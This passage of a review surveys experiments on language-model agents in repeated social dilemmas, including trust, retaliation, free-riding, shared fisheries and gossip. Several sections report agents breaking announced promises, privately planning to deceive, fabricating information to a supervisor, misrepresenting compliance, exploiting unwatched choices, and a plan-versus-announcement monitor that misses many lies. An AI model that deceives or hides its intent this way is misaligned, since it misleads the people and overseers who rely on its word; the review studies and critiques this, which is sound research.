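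In another version, the scripted teammate got the first game wrong and the next ten right. In the games where the teammate was right, Opus averaged 2.1 checks and GPT-5.1 averaged 1.2, so both trusted it less than they would have without the early failure. Sonnet averaged 2.2 with or without the failure. GPT-5.1 aimed nearly half its checks at the teammate that had failed, compared with 7% for its version without memory. The two Claude models didn't single that teammate out after one failure.

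Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the two failures came four games apart. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen concludes that failures close together sustain suspicion for longer, perhaps because they form a story about an unreliable partner and scattered failures don't. The timing of the failures changed whom the Claude models checked, but the total number of checks hardly changed.

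This may be a sensible way to respond to mistakes, since two failures in a row suggest a lasting fault and two separate ones suggest occasional slips. But the experiment used only five to ten runs per condition, and it concerns trust in a teammate's competence. The scripted agent was not designed to cheat, and a model that quickly trusts a teammate again after a wrong answer may not do so after a betrayal.

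Distrust was also harmful. In the versions where the teammate sometimes failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most often and had a survival rate of 44%, against 84% for GPT-5.1. Nearly all of its deaths came from rounds where nobody submitted a password.

### Agents that don't retaliate

An agent that never retaliates is no threat to its partner, but its partner can exploit it. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) examined this with five small open models. Three were reasoning models, and two were instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason at length before answering. All five played 30-round matches against four scripted partners, with fifty matches for each. The prompt announced the number of rounds and told the models to maximise their total score.

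Two of the scripted partners were extortionate, cooperating only some of the time after the model cooperated and never after it defected. The other two were generous, always cooperating after the model cooperated and sometimes after it defected. In an earlier experiment with the same strategies, people kept cooperating with generous partners but resisted extortionate ones.

| Difference in cooperation rate, in percentage points | Generous minus extortionate partners | After mutual cooperation minus after only the partner defected |
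|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B (reasoning)** | 53 | 93 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning)** | 33 | 47 |
| **Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning)** | 2 | 9 |
| **Gemma 3 12B (instruction-tuned)** | 7 | 14 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-tuned)** | −12 | −28 |

Tit for tat would score 100 in the right-hand column, and an agent that always cooperated would score 0. Llama's negative score means it cooperated more after its partner exploited it. Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models comply passively, while reasoning models focus on short-term gains and neglect the signals that build cooperation. The two kinds of model differ less clearly than the group averages suggest, because Gemma scored higher than Olmo on both measures.

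Giving in to the extortionate partners was also somewhat reasonable, since even against the harsher one, always cooperating earns more than always defecting. The harsher partner cooperated 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and 54% of the time after it had defected against a cooperator. Against a model that always cooperates, it therefore cooperates in about 64% of rounds. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 points, so the model averages 1.9 points a round and the extortionist 3.7. If the model always defects, the extortionist never cooperates and both get 1 point a round.

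The model therefore nearly doubles its score by putting up with the unfairness. Steady cooperation earns more than steady defection against all four partners. A model could follow the instruction to maximise its score by cooperating with everyone, and it would score zero on both measures. Retaliation might teach a human extortionist to behave better, but it can't change a scripted partner's strategy.

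The reasoning models' written explanations support the claim that they were short-sighted. Qwen estimated the chance that its partner would cooperate, treated that chance as fixed, and concluded that defecting had a higher payoff in the current round. This is the argument for defecting in a single prisoner's dilemma, and it ignores how a move affects later rounds. The mistake hurts the model against the extortionate partners, because once both players are defecting, only a cooperative move by the model can restart cooperation.

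Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in one round may not lead to the highest total score. The gap between Qwen's treatment of generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 points, while Llama's behaviour barely changed. At least one reasoning model could therefore reciprocate much better than it did by default, though they tested the reminder on only one model of each kind.

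An agent may also fail to retaliate out of confusion rather than forgiveness. When Fontana and colleagues gave Llama 2 the full history of a match against a partner that always defected, it learned to defect within about ten rounds, but then gradually returned to cooperating and did so completely after round 50. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 favoured cooperation and struggled to use long prompts.

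An agent's harmlessness can work against the person it negotiates for. An agent that accepts 1.9 points while the other side takes 3.7 hasn't betrayed its partner, but it may have let that person down.

### Agents that exploit the defenceless

Exploiting a partner who always cooperates is the clearest warning sign in these games. The agent has no defection to retaliate against, and a long run of defections is unlikely to be a mistake. The agent may fear that the partner will defect, but that explanation becomes less plausible each time the partner cooperates.

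Claude 2 and text-davinci-003 defected in 90% of rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The standard prompt described the game in terms of winning points but didn't tell the models to maximise them, so they weren't defecting to follow an instruction. Text-davinci-003 also treated aggressive partners better than peaceful ones, defecting in only 40% of rounds against a partner that always defected.

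GPT-4 may have needed only the right information to behave similarly. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. They were testing whether GPT-4 kept defecting after a single defection because it failed to predict that its partner would cooperate again, and the result suggests that this was not the reason. GPT-4 may have been exploiting a partner that wouldn't retaliate, or responding to the announced defection. Telling GPT-4 that its partner would always cooperate would distinguish these explanations.

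An agent that does well in a tournament may have exploited its partners. Singh and colleagues entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies. Matches lasted exactly 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models did at least as well as the best of these strategies and were nice, quick to retaliate and generous. They also report that the models built up a growing number of wins over their opponents. But a player can outscore its partner only by defecting against a cooperating partner more often than the partner does the same to it. Tit for tat never does this, and a truly generous player would find it harder still. The wins therefore suggest that the models exploited at least some of their opponents.

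Singh and colleagues also had some partners change strategy mid-match to see how quickly the models and ten human players adapted. The paper's results are inconsistent. In its table, the models adapted in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but according to the introduction, the models were slower. According to the conclusion, people cooperated more after the change, but in the table they cooperated slightly less. The main text also doesn't name the models, so the experiment can't show how they compare with people.

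*SODE* provides weaker evidence of exploitation. In single-round games, Jung and colleagues showed each model its partner's reputation score and told it whether anyone would learn of its choice. When the choice was private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the best possible score than against those with the next best. The researchers see this as a tendency to exploit highly trustworthy partners when nobody will find out. The effect was small and appeared at only one point on the eleven-point reputation scale.

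In another test, five copies of one model played ten-round matches with each other, and in some groups two of the five had instructions to be patient and forgiving. Among the copies without these instructions, Llama and Gemma, the two models that seemed too compliant with extortionists, cooperated about 12 and 9 percentage points less when the forgiving players were present. Qwen and DeepSeek cooperated more.

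When the last round is announced, an agent can defect in it without facing retaliation. Affonso's matches had ten rounds, and the sample prompt states the number of rounds but doesn't include an instruction to maximise points. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and 57% of the time in round 10, well above the 10% to 20% that Affonso gives as typical for people. The average covers all its partners, including some that defected, so part of the decline is probably retaliation. Affonso suggests that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not be inclined to apply backward induction.

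Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but in no tenth rounds. Retaliation can't explain this, because it defected in the tenth round even against partners that had cooperated throughout. In its written reasoning, it often discussed trust and reputation during the first nine rounds, then strategy and defection in the last. Kreps and colleagues' theory predicts this behaviour for a selfish player imitating a reciprocator.

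Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2% of its moves, compared with 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it defected in the last round of every match. A cooperation rate averaged over the whole match would hide this and make the newer Google models look simply better.

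## Whether agents keep their promises over many rounds

An agent that defects without saying anything has been selfish, but one that defects after promising to cooperate has also misled anyone who believed it. Moves alone don't show this difference. If agents announce their moves in advance, a tester can check whether they keep their word. If each agent also writes a private plan before its announcement, the tester can compare what it planned, said and did. Like the private notes that some models wrote in So Long Sucker, these plans help to distinguish a promise made in bad faith from one the agent later decided to break.

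Economists call an announcement *cheap talk* if it has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. In a single prisoner's dilemma, self-interested players have no reason to believe each other's promises. When the same players meet again, a liar risks being ignored in later rounds. Repetition can therefore give a self-interested agent a reason to keep its promises as well as to cooperate.

### Plan, announcement, action

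In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then made public announcements one after another, each seeing the earlier ones, and finally chose their actions. The researchers prompted the agents to maximise their own payout.

- In the diner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, and an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Ordering the expensive dish adds 6 to the bill, but the diner pays only 1.2 of that, so it always pays. If everyone orders cheap, each ends up with 3, and if everyone orders expensive, each gets 2.
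- The public goods game works as it did in *CoopEval*, but with five players, who can each contribute up to 5 tokens.
- In the tragedy of the commons, each player catches up to 5 fish. If the total exceeds 15, the lake collapses and nobody gets any.
- In the volunteer's dilemma, volunteers get 0 and the others get 1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5.
- In the El Farol bar game, going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half the players go and loses 5 otherwise. Staying home pays 0.
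- In the weakest link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own.

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Of the 126 conditions, 18 used five copies of one model and 108 mixed two models. Each condition ran 20 times. After every round, the agents saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, then rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Those ratings went into their next planning prompt.

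An agent breaks its announcement if it acts differently from what it announced. The break counts as premeditated if the agent's plan also differed from the announcement. In the diner's dilemma, Claude made 1,000 announcements and broke 267. Its plan had contradicted the announcement in 262 of those cases, so its premeditation rate was 98%. The count is less clear in games with more than two options, where an agent might plan 2, announce 5 and do 0. Shi and colleagues say they don't treat this as premeditated, but their formula includes it.

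### The same model, honest and dishonest

The table shows how often each model broke its announcements when grouped with copies of itself. The percentage in brackets is the share of those breaks that were premeditated.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma** | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| **Public goods** | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
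| **Tragedy of the commons** | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.2% (28%) |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| **El Farol bar** | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| **Weakest link** | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

Claude ranged from 0% to 61.9% and Llama from 10.2% to 98.6%, so Shi and colleagues conclude that deception is not a fixed trait of a model. A model's score in one game would therefore be of little use for predicting its behavior in the others.

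Claude's perfect record in the weakest link game is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because Claude had nothing to gain by breaking its word. Every copy earned the maximum of 5 in every round, and any copy that put in less effort than the others would have lost a point for each unit it held back. Llama's record in the tragedy of the commons is more interesting, because a copy could usually have taken more fish than it announced without penalty, but rarely did. Together the copies caught about 10 fish a round, and the lake could support a catch of 15. However, they may not have noticed the opportunity, and taking the spare fish would not have hurt anyone.

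Broken promises hurt every agent in the first round of the volunteer's dilemma. Of the 100 Claude agents, 60 announced that they would volunteer, but none did, so all 100 lost 5 points each.

Most broken announcements were premeditated, but in four of the 17 cases where agents broke any, fewer than half of the breaks were premeditated. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, in the volunteer's dilemma. One likely reason is that an agent that plans to volunteer no longer needs to once another agent has promised to. In their introduction, Shi and colleagues report a premeditation rate above 96% for GPT-5.2 in the El Farol game, but their full results imply 32%.

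### After the first round

Agents broke 70% of their announcements in the first round, 50% in the second and 44% in the last, averaged over all 18 combinations of model and game. These rates differed widely between models.

| | Broken in round 1 | Broken in round 2 | Broken in round 10 | Average payoff in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma: GPT** | 90% | 97% | 92% | 2.00 |
| **Diner's dilemma: Claude** | 100% | 6% | 21% | 2.00 |
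| **Diner's dilemma: Llama** | 96% | 99% | 98% | 3.00 |
| **Public goods: GPT** | 97% | 62% | 5% | 5.03 |
| **Public goods: Claude** | 100% | 17% | 8% | 6.07 |
| **Public goods: Llama** | 89% | 87% | 90% | 5.21 |

In a one-round test of either game, all three models would have looked about equally dishonest, but differences emerged over ten rounds. Other changes were more gradual. Claude's rate in the tragedy of the commons fell from 95% to 41%, while GPT's rate in the volunteer's dilemma rose from 10% to 33%.

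However, agents that became more honest did not always cooperate. Claude's fall from 100% to 6% in the diner's dilemma came mostly from no longer promising to order cheap. It went on ordering expensive, and its average payoff stayed at 2, which is what each player gets when everyone orders expensive. Other players can at least plan around an honest defector more easily than a dishonest one. In the public goods game, GPT and Claude both ended up keeping over 90% of their announcements, but GPT announced that it would give almost nothing, while Claude gave about 2 of its 5 tokens on average.

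GPT kept making false promises in the diner's dilemma even when its copies rated each other's trustworthiness barely above 1 out of 5, so by then the promises probably deceived no one.

The prompts may explain part of the drop after the first round. At the start, they didn't mention later rounds, so the first round looked like a one-shot game to the agents. They also called the final choice private, although everyone saw it afterwards. In the second round, each agent's prompt included notes on who had broken their word, which showed that the players were meeting again and that broken promises did not stay secret. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the change may reflect sensitivity to the prompt rather than learning. Telling some groups about the later rounds in advance would help to distinguish the two. The prompts also never identified the last round, so the experiment can't show whether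 agents keep promises when they know no rounds remain.

### When the broken announcement was the selfish one

Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma, more than any other model, yet it was the only one whose copies cooperated with each other. In nearly every round, they announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 3 points each, while GPT's and Claude's copies earned 2.

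*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026), a companion study of one-round games, sorts broken announcements by their effects on the agent and the group. A *win-win* break benefits the agent without harming the group, while a *selfish* one benefits the agent at the group's expense. An *altruistic* break helps the group without benefiting the agent, and a *sabotaging* one helps neither. Llama's switch from expensive to cheap was altruistic because Llama lost 3.8 points and each of the other diners gained 1.2.

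Counting every mismatch as deception would therefore rank the most cooperative model in this game as the worst. Llama's copies seem to have made a similar mistake, because they gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5 despite cooperating almost every time.

The El Farol game has a similar problem. Llama's copies earned almost exactly 0, so they must have announced that they were going to the bar and then stayed home. Whatever caused these false announcements, Llama gained nothing from them, and two of the copies could have earned 10 each by going.

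### Promises the agent didn't make

The companion study tested nine models in the same six games, but each game lasted one round and the researchers assigned the announcements. This let them test each model on every possible combination of announcements. For example, a model read that it had announced a cheap dish, read what the others had announced, and then chose its action. On average, the models broke 56.6% of their assigned announcements, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

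These models may have been ignoring the announcements rather than deciding to break them. Half of the assigned announcements in the diner's dilemma were "cheap", so a model that always orders expensive breaks 50% of them. In the public goods game, five of the six possible announcements promise a contribution, so a model that never contributes breaks 83%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini broke exactly 50% and 83%. A low rate is equally ambiguous. Qwen3-30B kept every announcement in the public goods game, perhaps because it was just repeating the number in its prompt.

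The models' written reasoning fits this interpretation. GPT-5.1 rated over 20,000 of the models' explanations for breaking their announcements, looking for signs that they knew they were breaking their word. Most models usually showed little or no such awareness. Shi and colleagues infer that the models were mostly maximising their payoffs without reflection, not deliberately deceiving anyone.

In the repeated games, by contrast, agents often wrote plans to say one thing and do another. The two findings are compatible because those agents made their own announcements, and the planning prompt asked separately what they would do and what they would say. Asking separately may also have suggested that the answers could differ.

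The studies used different models and different ways of producing announcements, so comparing their overall rates would not show the effect of repetition. The change from round to round within the repeated games is better evidence.

### Mixed groups

In the mixed groups, one or two agents of one model played with three or four of another. Llama lost the most in the diner's dilemma. A single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 points a round with four GPT agents, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last and could hear the others first.

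Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. This could explain the games with GPT, which broke 79% of its announcements there, but it doesn't explain the games with Claude very well. The payoffs imply that the four Claude agents almost always ordered expensive, while Llama ordered cheap about half the time. But Claude broke only 14% of its announcements in these groups, so it usually announced expensive, and false promises can't have misled Llama very often. Llama seems to have done roughly what it did with its own copies, announcing expensive and ordering cheap, but with partners who didn't order cheap in return.

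Llama didn't always lose, either. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the reported payoffs were 4.38 for Llama and 1.53 for GPT, a reversal that Shi and colleagues don't discuss.

GPT and Claude earned the same when they played together because both always ordered the expensive option. Shi and colleagues report that both began by promising to order the cheap one and were announcing honestly by the fourth round. That fits the match with one GPT agent and four Claude agents. It can't be right for the match with one Claude agent and four GPT agents, where the two models broke 44% and 66% of their announcements over the whole match. If they had been honest from the fourth round on, they would have broken at most 30%.

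A difference in payoffs also doesn't prove exploitation. In the El Farol game, a single Claude agent that announced last earned 8.55 points a round while its four Llama partners earned almost nothing. But the Llama agents mostly stayed home, which earns 0 points whatever Claude does, so Claude took nothing from them by going to the empty bar.

### How far to believe a written plan

A model's written plan may not reflect the computation that determines the model's choice. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their measure as self-reported premeditation rather than verified intent. A model might write that it plans to deceive because such plans are common in stories about strategic games, or it might omit its real reason.

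The plan can also influence the action directly, because the later prompts showed each agent what it had planned. An agent that reads "announce cheap, choose expensive" may follow that plan simply because it is in the prompt. Researchers could test this by removing or rewriting the plan before the final choice. If the agent then acted differently, the written plan had influenced its action; otherwise, something else probably determined the choice.

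An agent's plan may help predict its behaviour even if it doesn't reveal the agent's reasons. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever an agent's announcement contradicted its plan would have caught nearly every broken announcement in the diner's dilemma, but missed about 95% of GPT's in the volunteer's dilemma. In the El Farol game, 45% of its alarms about Claude would have been false, because Claude went on to do what it had announced.

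### A longer series of tasks

Promises at work are often about doing a job properly, and nobody may check until much later. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with three language-model agents. A worker carried out 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, from estimating the market to planning the launch. A supervisor gave feedback, allowed up to three attempts at each task and kept a running score of its trust in the worker. An auditor then read the whole history and marked where the worker had deceived the supervisor.

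The researchers also introduced problems, such as missing data or an investor's ultimatum, at four levels of pressure. They tested 11 models as the worker, with 20 runs each. The share of interactions in which the auditor found deception ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Most of the deception was false information rather than omissions or evasive answers. In a separate test of two models, deception increased as pressure rose from low to high. At the critical level, GPT-4o deceived less, apparently because it responded to the emergency by reminding itself to be honest.

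Models that deceived more earned less of the supervisor's trust. Xu and colleagues conclude that deception erodes trust, but poor work could produce the same pattern. If a worker lacks data and invents a figure, the supervisor may lose confidence in it and the auditor may mark it as deceptive, even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone. Xu and colleagues checked the auditor's judgments against people's, but people reading the same text would also have trouble telling a lie from a guess.

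The auditor found 7.1% more deception when it could read the full record than when it saw only the step after each problem, a smaller gain than one might expect. Some of the extra cases were omissions or false statements that came several turns after the problem, which a short test would miss.

The researchers also describe "chains of deception", in which a worker gradually departs from its instructions and eventually makes things up. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to include a particular identifier when citing documents. Gemini claimed to have "internalized the requirements" but kept citing them incorrectly. Xu and colleagues think Gemini meant to misrepresent its compliance, but it may have been unable to do what it said it would. A tester could check this by giving Gemini only the citation task. If it cited the documents correctly, inability would be a much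 less likely explanation.

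## Groups and changing partners

In a two-player game, retaliating by defecting hurts only the partner who cheated, but in a group it usually means no longer contributing to something everyone shares, which also hurts innocent members. When partners change, the victim of a betrayal may never meet the betrayer again and so have no chance to retaliate.

### Free-riding in a group of three

Suppose A, B and C play the public goods game described earlier, but with 20 tokens each. The common pot still grows by half, and all three share it equally. A free-rider is a player who contributes nothing but still takes a share.

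| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 30 | – |
| **2** | 20 | 40 |
| **1** | 10 | 30 |
| **0** | – | 20 |

If A and B contribute and C does not, C ends with 40 tokens instead of 30. Free-riding earns C an extra 10 tokens whatever the others do.

If B punishes C by no longer contributing, C drops from 40 tokens to 30 and A drops from 20 to 10, so A loses as much as C. B rises from 20 to 30 and looks like a second free-rider. If A then punishes B the same way, nobody contributes and all three end with 20.

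Retaliation by one player is also weaker in a larger group. With seven players and a pot that grows by 60%, a lone free-rider gains about 15 tokens and loses fewer than 5 of them if one other player stops contributing.

In theory, the threat of retaliation can still sustain cooperation. If all three players use grim trigger, a free-rider gains 10 tokens once and then loses 10 in every later round, so cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2, as in the two-player game. But the players can punish a free-rider only by ending cooperation for everyone, and a single mistake would trigger this punishment.

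### Paying to punish

Groups can avoid this problem if members can punish a free-rider directly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models that option. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round, and the pot grew by 60%. Each round, agents first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. After contributing, members of the sanctioning group could spend up to 20 further tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3.

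This kind of punishment spares innocent members, but the punisher gives up some of its own payoff, so each member would rather someone else did it. The agents' labels also changed every round, so no agent could track a particular free-rider over time.

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
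| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning effort** | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The last five rows show reasoning models from OpenAI, which contributed less than the other four models. Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to more cooperation and may even harm it. The prompts didn't tell the models to maximise their tokens, so an instruction can't explain the free-riding. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

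The evidence that reasoning makes models free-ride is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Most of the free-riding came from the two o1 models. At medium effort, o3-mini always chose the sanctioning group and never free-rode, and it contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. However, o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each played only one game, while the others played five. The two sets of models also differ in ways other than how much they reason, and all of them are now old.

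People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure. But to enforce cooperation, they used punishments more often than rewards, while every model did the opposite. A reward leaves the group's total unchanged because it only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment takes 4 tokens in total from the two members involved. Rewards may, however, do less to deter a free-rider.

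### Sharing a lake

People can also free-ride by taking too much from a shared resource. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to test how language models handle this. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses.

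Each agent can take 10 tons a month without depleting the lake. If one takes 20 and the others take 10, the remaining 40 tons grow to only 80, and the sustainable catch falls to 8 tons each, even for the four who took only 10.

Most of the fifteen models never kept a shared resource going for the full 12 months. GPT-4o did best, lasting the year in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios. That fell to 33.3% when a newcomer told to pursue its own profit joined an established group. The others sometimes persuaded the newcomer to take less.

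Emptying the lake in the first month is a mistake even for a selfish agent, so these failures may not have been due to greed. Piatti and colleagues attribute them largely to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model, and each model passed or failed as it had in the original study. Of the newer models they tested, DeepSeek V3 passed, while groups of GPT-4o mini emptied the lake in the first month of every run. But GPT-4o mini lasted all 12 months when the prompt stated how much everyone could take before the stock shrank. Piatti and colleagues had designed this hint to make agents ask what would happen if everybody acted as they did. The hint also gives them the result of the arithmetic, so the improvement doesn't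 show that the agents became less selfish.

Curvo and colleagues then mixed the models. A single GPT-4o mini began by overfishing, but four DeepSeek agents talked it into taking less, and the lake lasted the year in every run. With two GPT-4o minis and three DeepSeeks, the lake lasted the year in one run out of three. With three GPT-4o minis, it collapsed in the first month. A tester who saw GPT-4o mini only with four restrained agents would greatly overestimate how well it cooperates.

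The story used to present the game also mattered. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version with the same mathematics in which housemates must remove trash before it makes the house unliveable. GPT-4o mini passed that version without any hint.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents pass laws for a lake they all fished. The agents wrote each law as a short program and previewed its effects before voting. A law could fine an agent that overfished, so the others didn't have to punish it by overfishing too. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, no agent starved in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

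Laws hardly helped when the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents. At least one agent starved in 39 of the 40 runs with laws and in every run without them. The agents often proposed laws that would remove a member so that the rest could survive, but they passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named the member. Some agents also turned against their own proposals when they saw whom the law would remove. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% of the time when it named Qwen. An agent's support for a general rule is therefore weak evidence that it will accept the rule when the rule harms it.

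### Partners who never meet again

Researchers often use the donor game to study cooperation with changing partners. In each round, one player can give up some points so that another player gains more, for example giving up 1 point so that the other gains 3. The players then switch roles and find new partners, and no pair meets twice.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues prove in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) that self-interested players will never give if only the donor and recipient know what happened. The recipient can't return the favour, and nobody else has a reason to reward the donor. If everyone can see each donor's choice, players can follow a rule of helping only those who have never refused to give. A donor then loses 1 point now and gains 3 in the next round if there is one, so giving is worthwhile when 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

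The players still have to agree on how to use the information, and *CoopEval*'s lower scores with changing partners suggest that this is difficult for models. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had earlier tested whether groups of agents could develop a rule for using such information over time. Twelve copies of a model played a donor game in which recipients got twice what the donor gave up. Donors saw what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before it, and so on for up to three steps. After each generation, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

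Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous in three of its five runs. GPT-4o gave less over time in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little overall change. In the three Claude runs where generosity rose, the first generation gave 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may need to start above some threshold to grow. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they show that one group's behaviour can be a poor guide to how another group of the same model will behave.

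Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's. Groups of Claude agents became richer with this option, though they rarely used it. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became poorer, so having a way to punish is not enough if agents use it badly.

### Gossip

Zhu and colleagues let agents respond to bad treatment while giving up less of their own payoff. After each round of their donor game, the recipient could send everyone a message about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The agents had instructions to pursue their own long-term interest, and the game had no fixed end.

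| Share of decisions to give | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning on** | 0% | 100% |
| **DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning off** | 0% | 94% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% |
| **Kimi K2** | 0% | 73% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues dispute the conclusion of *Corrupted by Reasoning*, arguing that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives rather than being less cooperative by nature. When the game had a known end, the models they class as reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some of the others gave often. Both papers may be right about their own experiments, but responding to incentives doesn't fully explain why o1-mini free-rode, since it could have joined a group with sanctions and usually chose not to.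 In the game without a fixed end, turning on reasoning made little difference to DeepSeek V3.1, the only model tested both ways.

Gossip also worked when some of it was false. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that gave nothing, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 reduced cooperation sharply unless the agents had been told which number meant approval. Even when told, several models did worse than with full messages, perhaps because agents couldn't use a number to explain why someone refused to give.

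DeepSeek V3.1 treated every partner well when partners could complain, and none well when they couldn't. The instruction to pursue its own interest may explain this. The change from 0% to 100% is impressive, but it is also worrying for a tester, because someone who saw only the games with gossip could easily mistake this behaviour for kindness to strangers.

### Competition between teams

Rivalry between groups might also make agents more cooperative. Some researchers think that people came to cooperate even with strangers through a combination of repeated dealings and competition between groups. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this idea with three small models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one version, six copies of a model played each other as individuals. In another, the copies were split into two teams of three and played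 only against the rival team. The third version combined these, with agents in the same teams playing both teammates and rivals.

| Share of cooperative moves (first moves in brackets) | Individuals | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 14B** | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| **Phi-4 reasoning** | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| **Cogito 14B** | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

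Qwen and Phi cooperated most in the combined version, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito didn't follow this pattern, and it also did worse when Tonini and Galke tested its understanding of the game.

Tonini and Galke call the first-move figures "one-shot cooperation" because the prompt hid the opponent's identity in the first round. But these were opening moves in matches that could last many rounds, so the agents still had reason to consider how their first move would affect later rounds. In the combined version, two of an agent's five possible opponents were also teammates. An agent that cared only about its team would therefore have more reason to cooperate with an unknown opponent in that version than in the one with only rivals.

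The instructions also differed. Individuals had to seek the highest personal score, teams facing only rivals had to seek the highest group score, and agents in the combined version had to seek both. Any of these differences might explain the rise in first-move cooperation. A cleaner test would give agents the same goal throughout and have them make a single decision with someone they know is outside their team.

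### Similar partners

An agent may also cooperate with a stranger because it believes the two of them think alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner, from 0% to 100%, before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but stopped at higher levels, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

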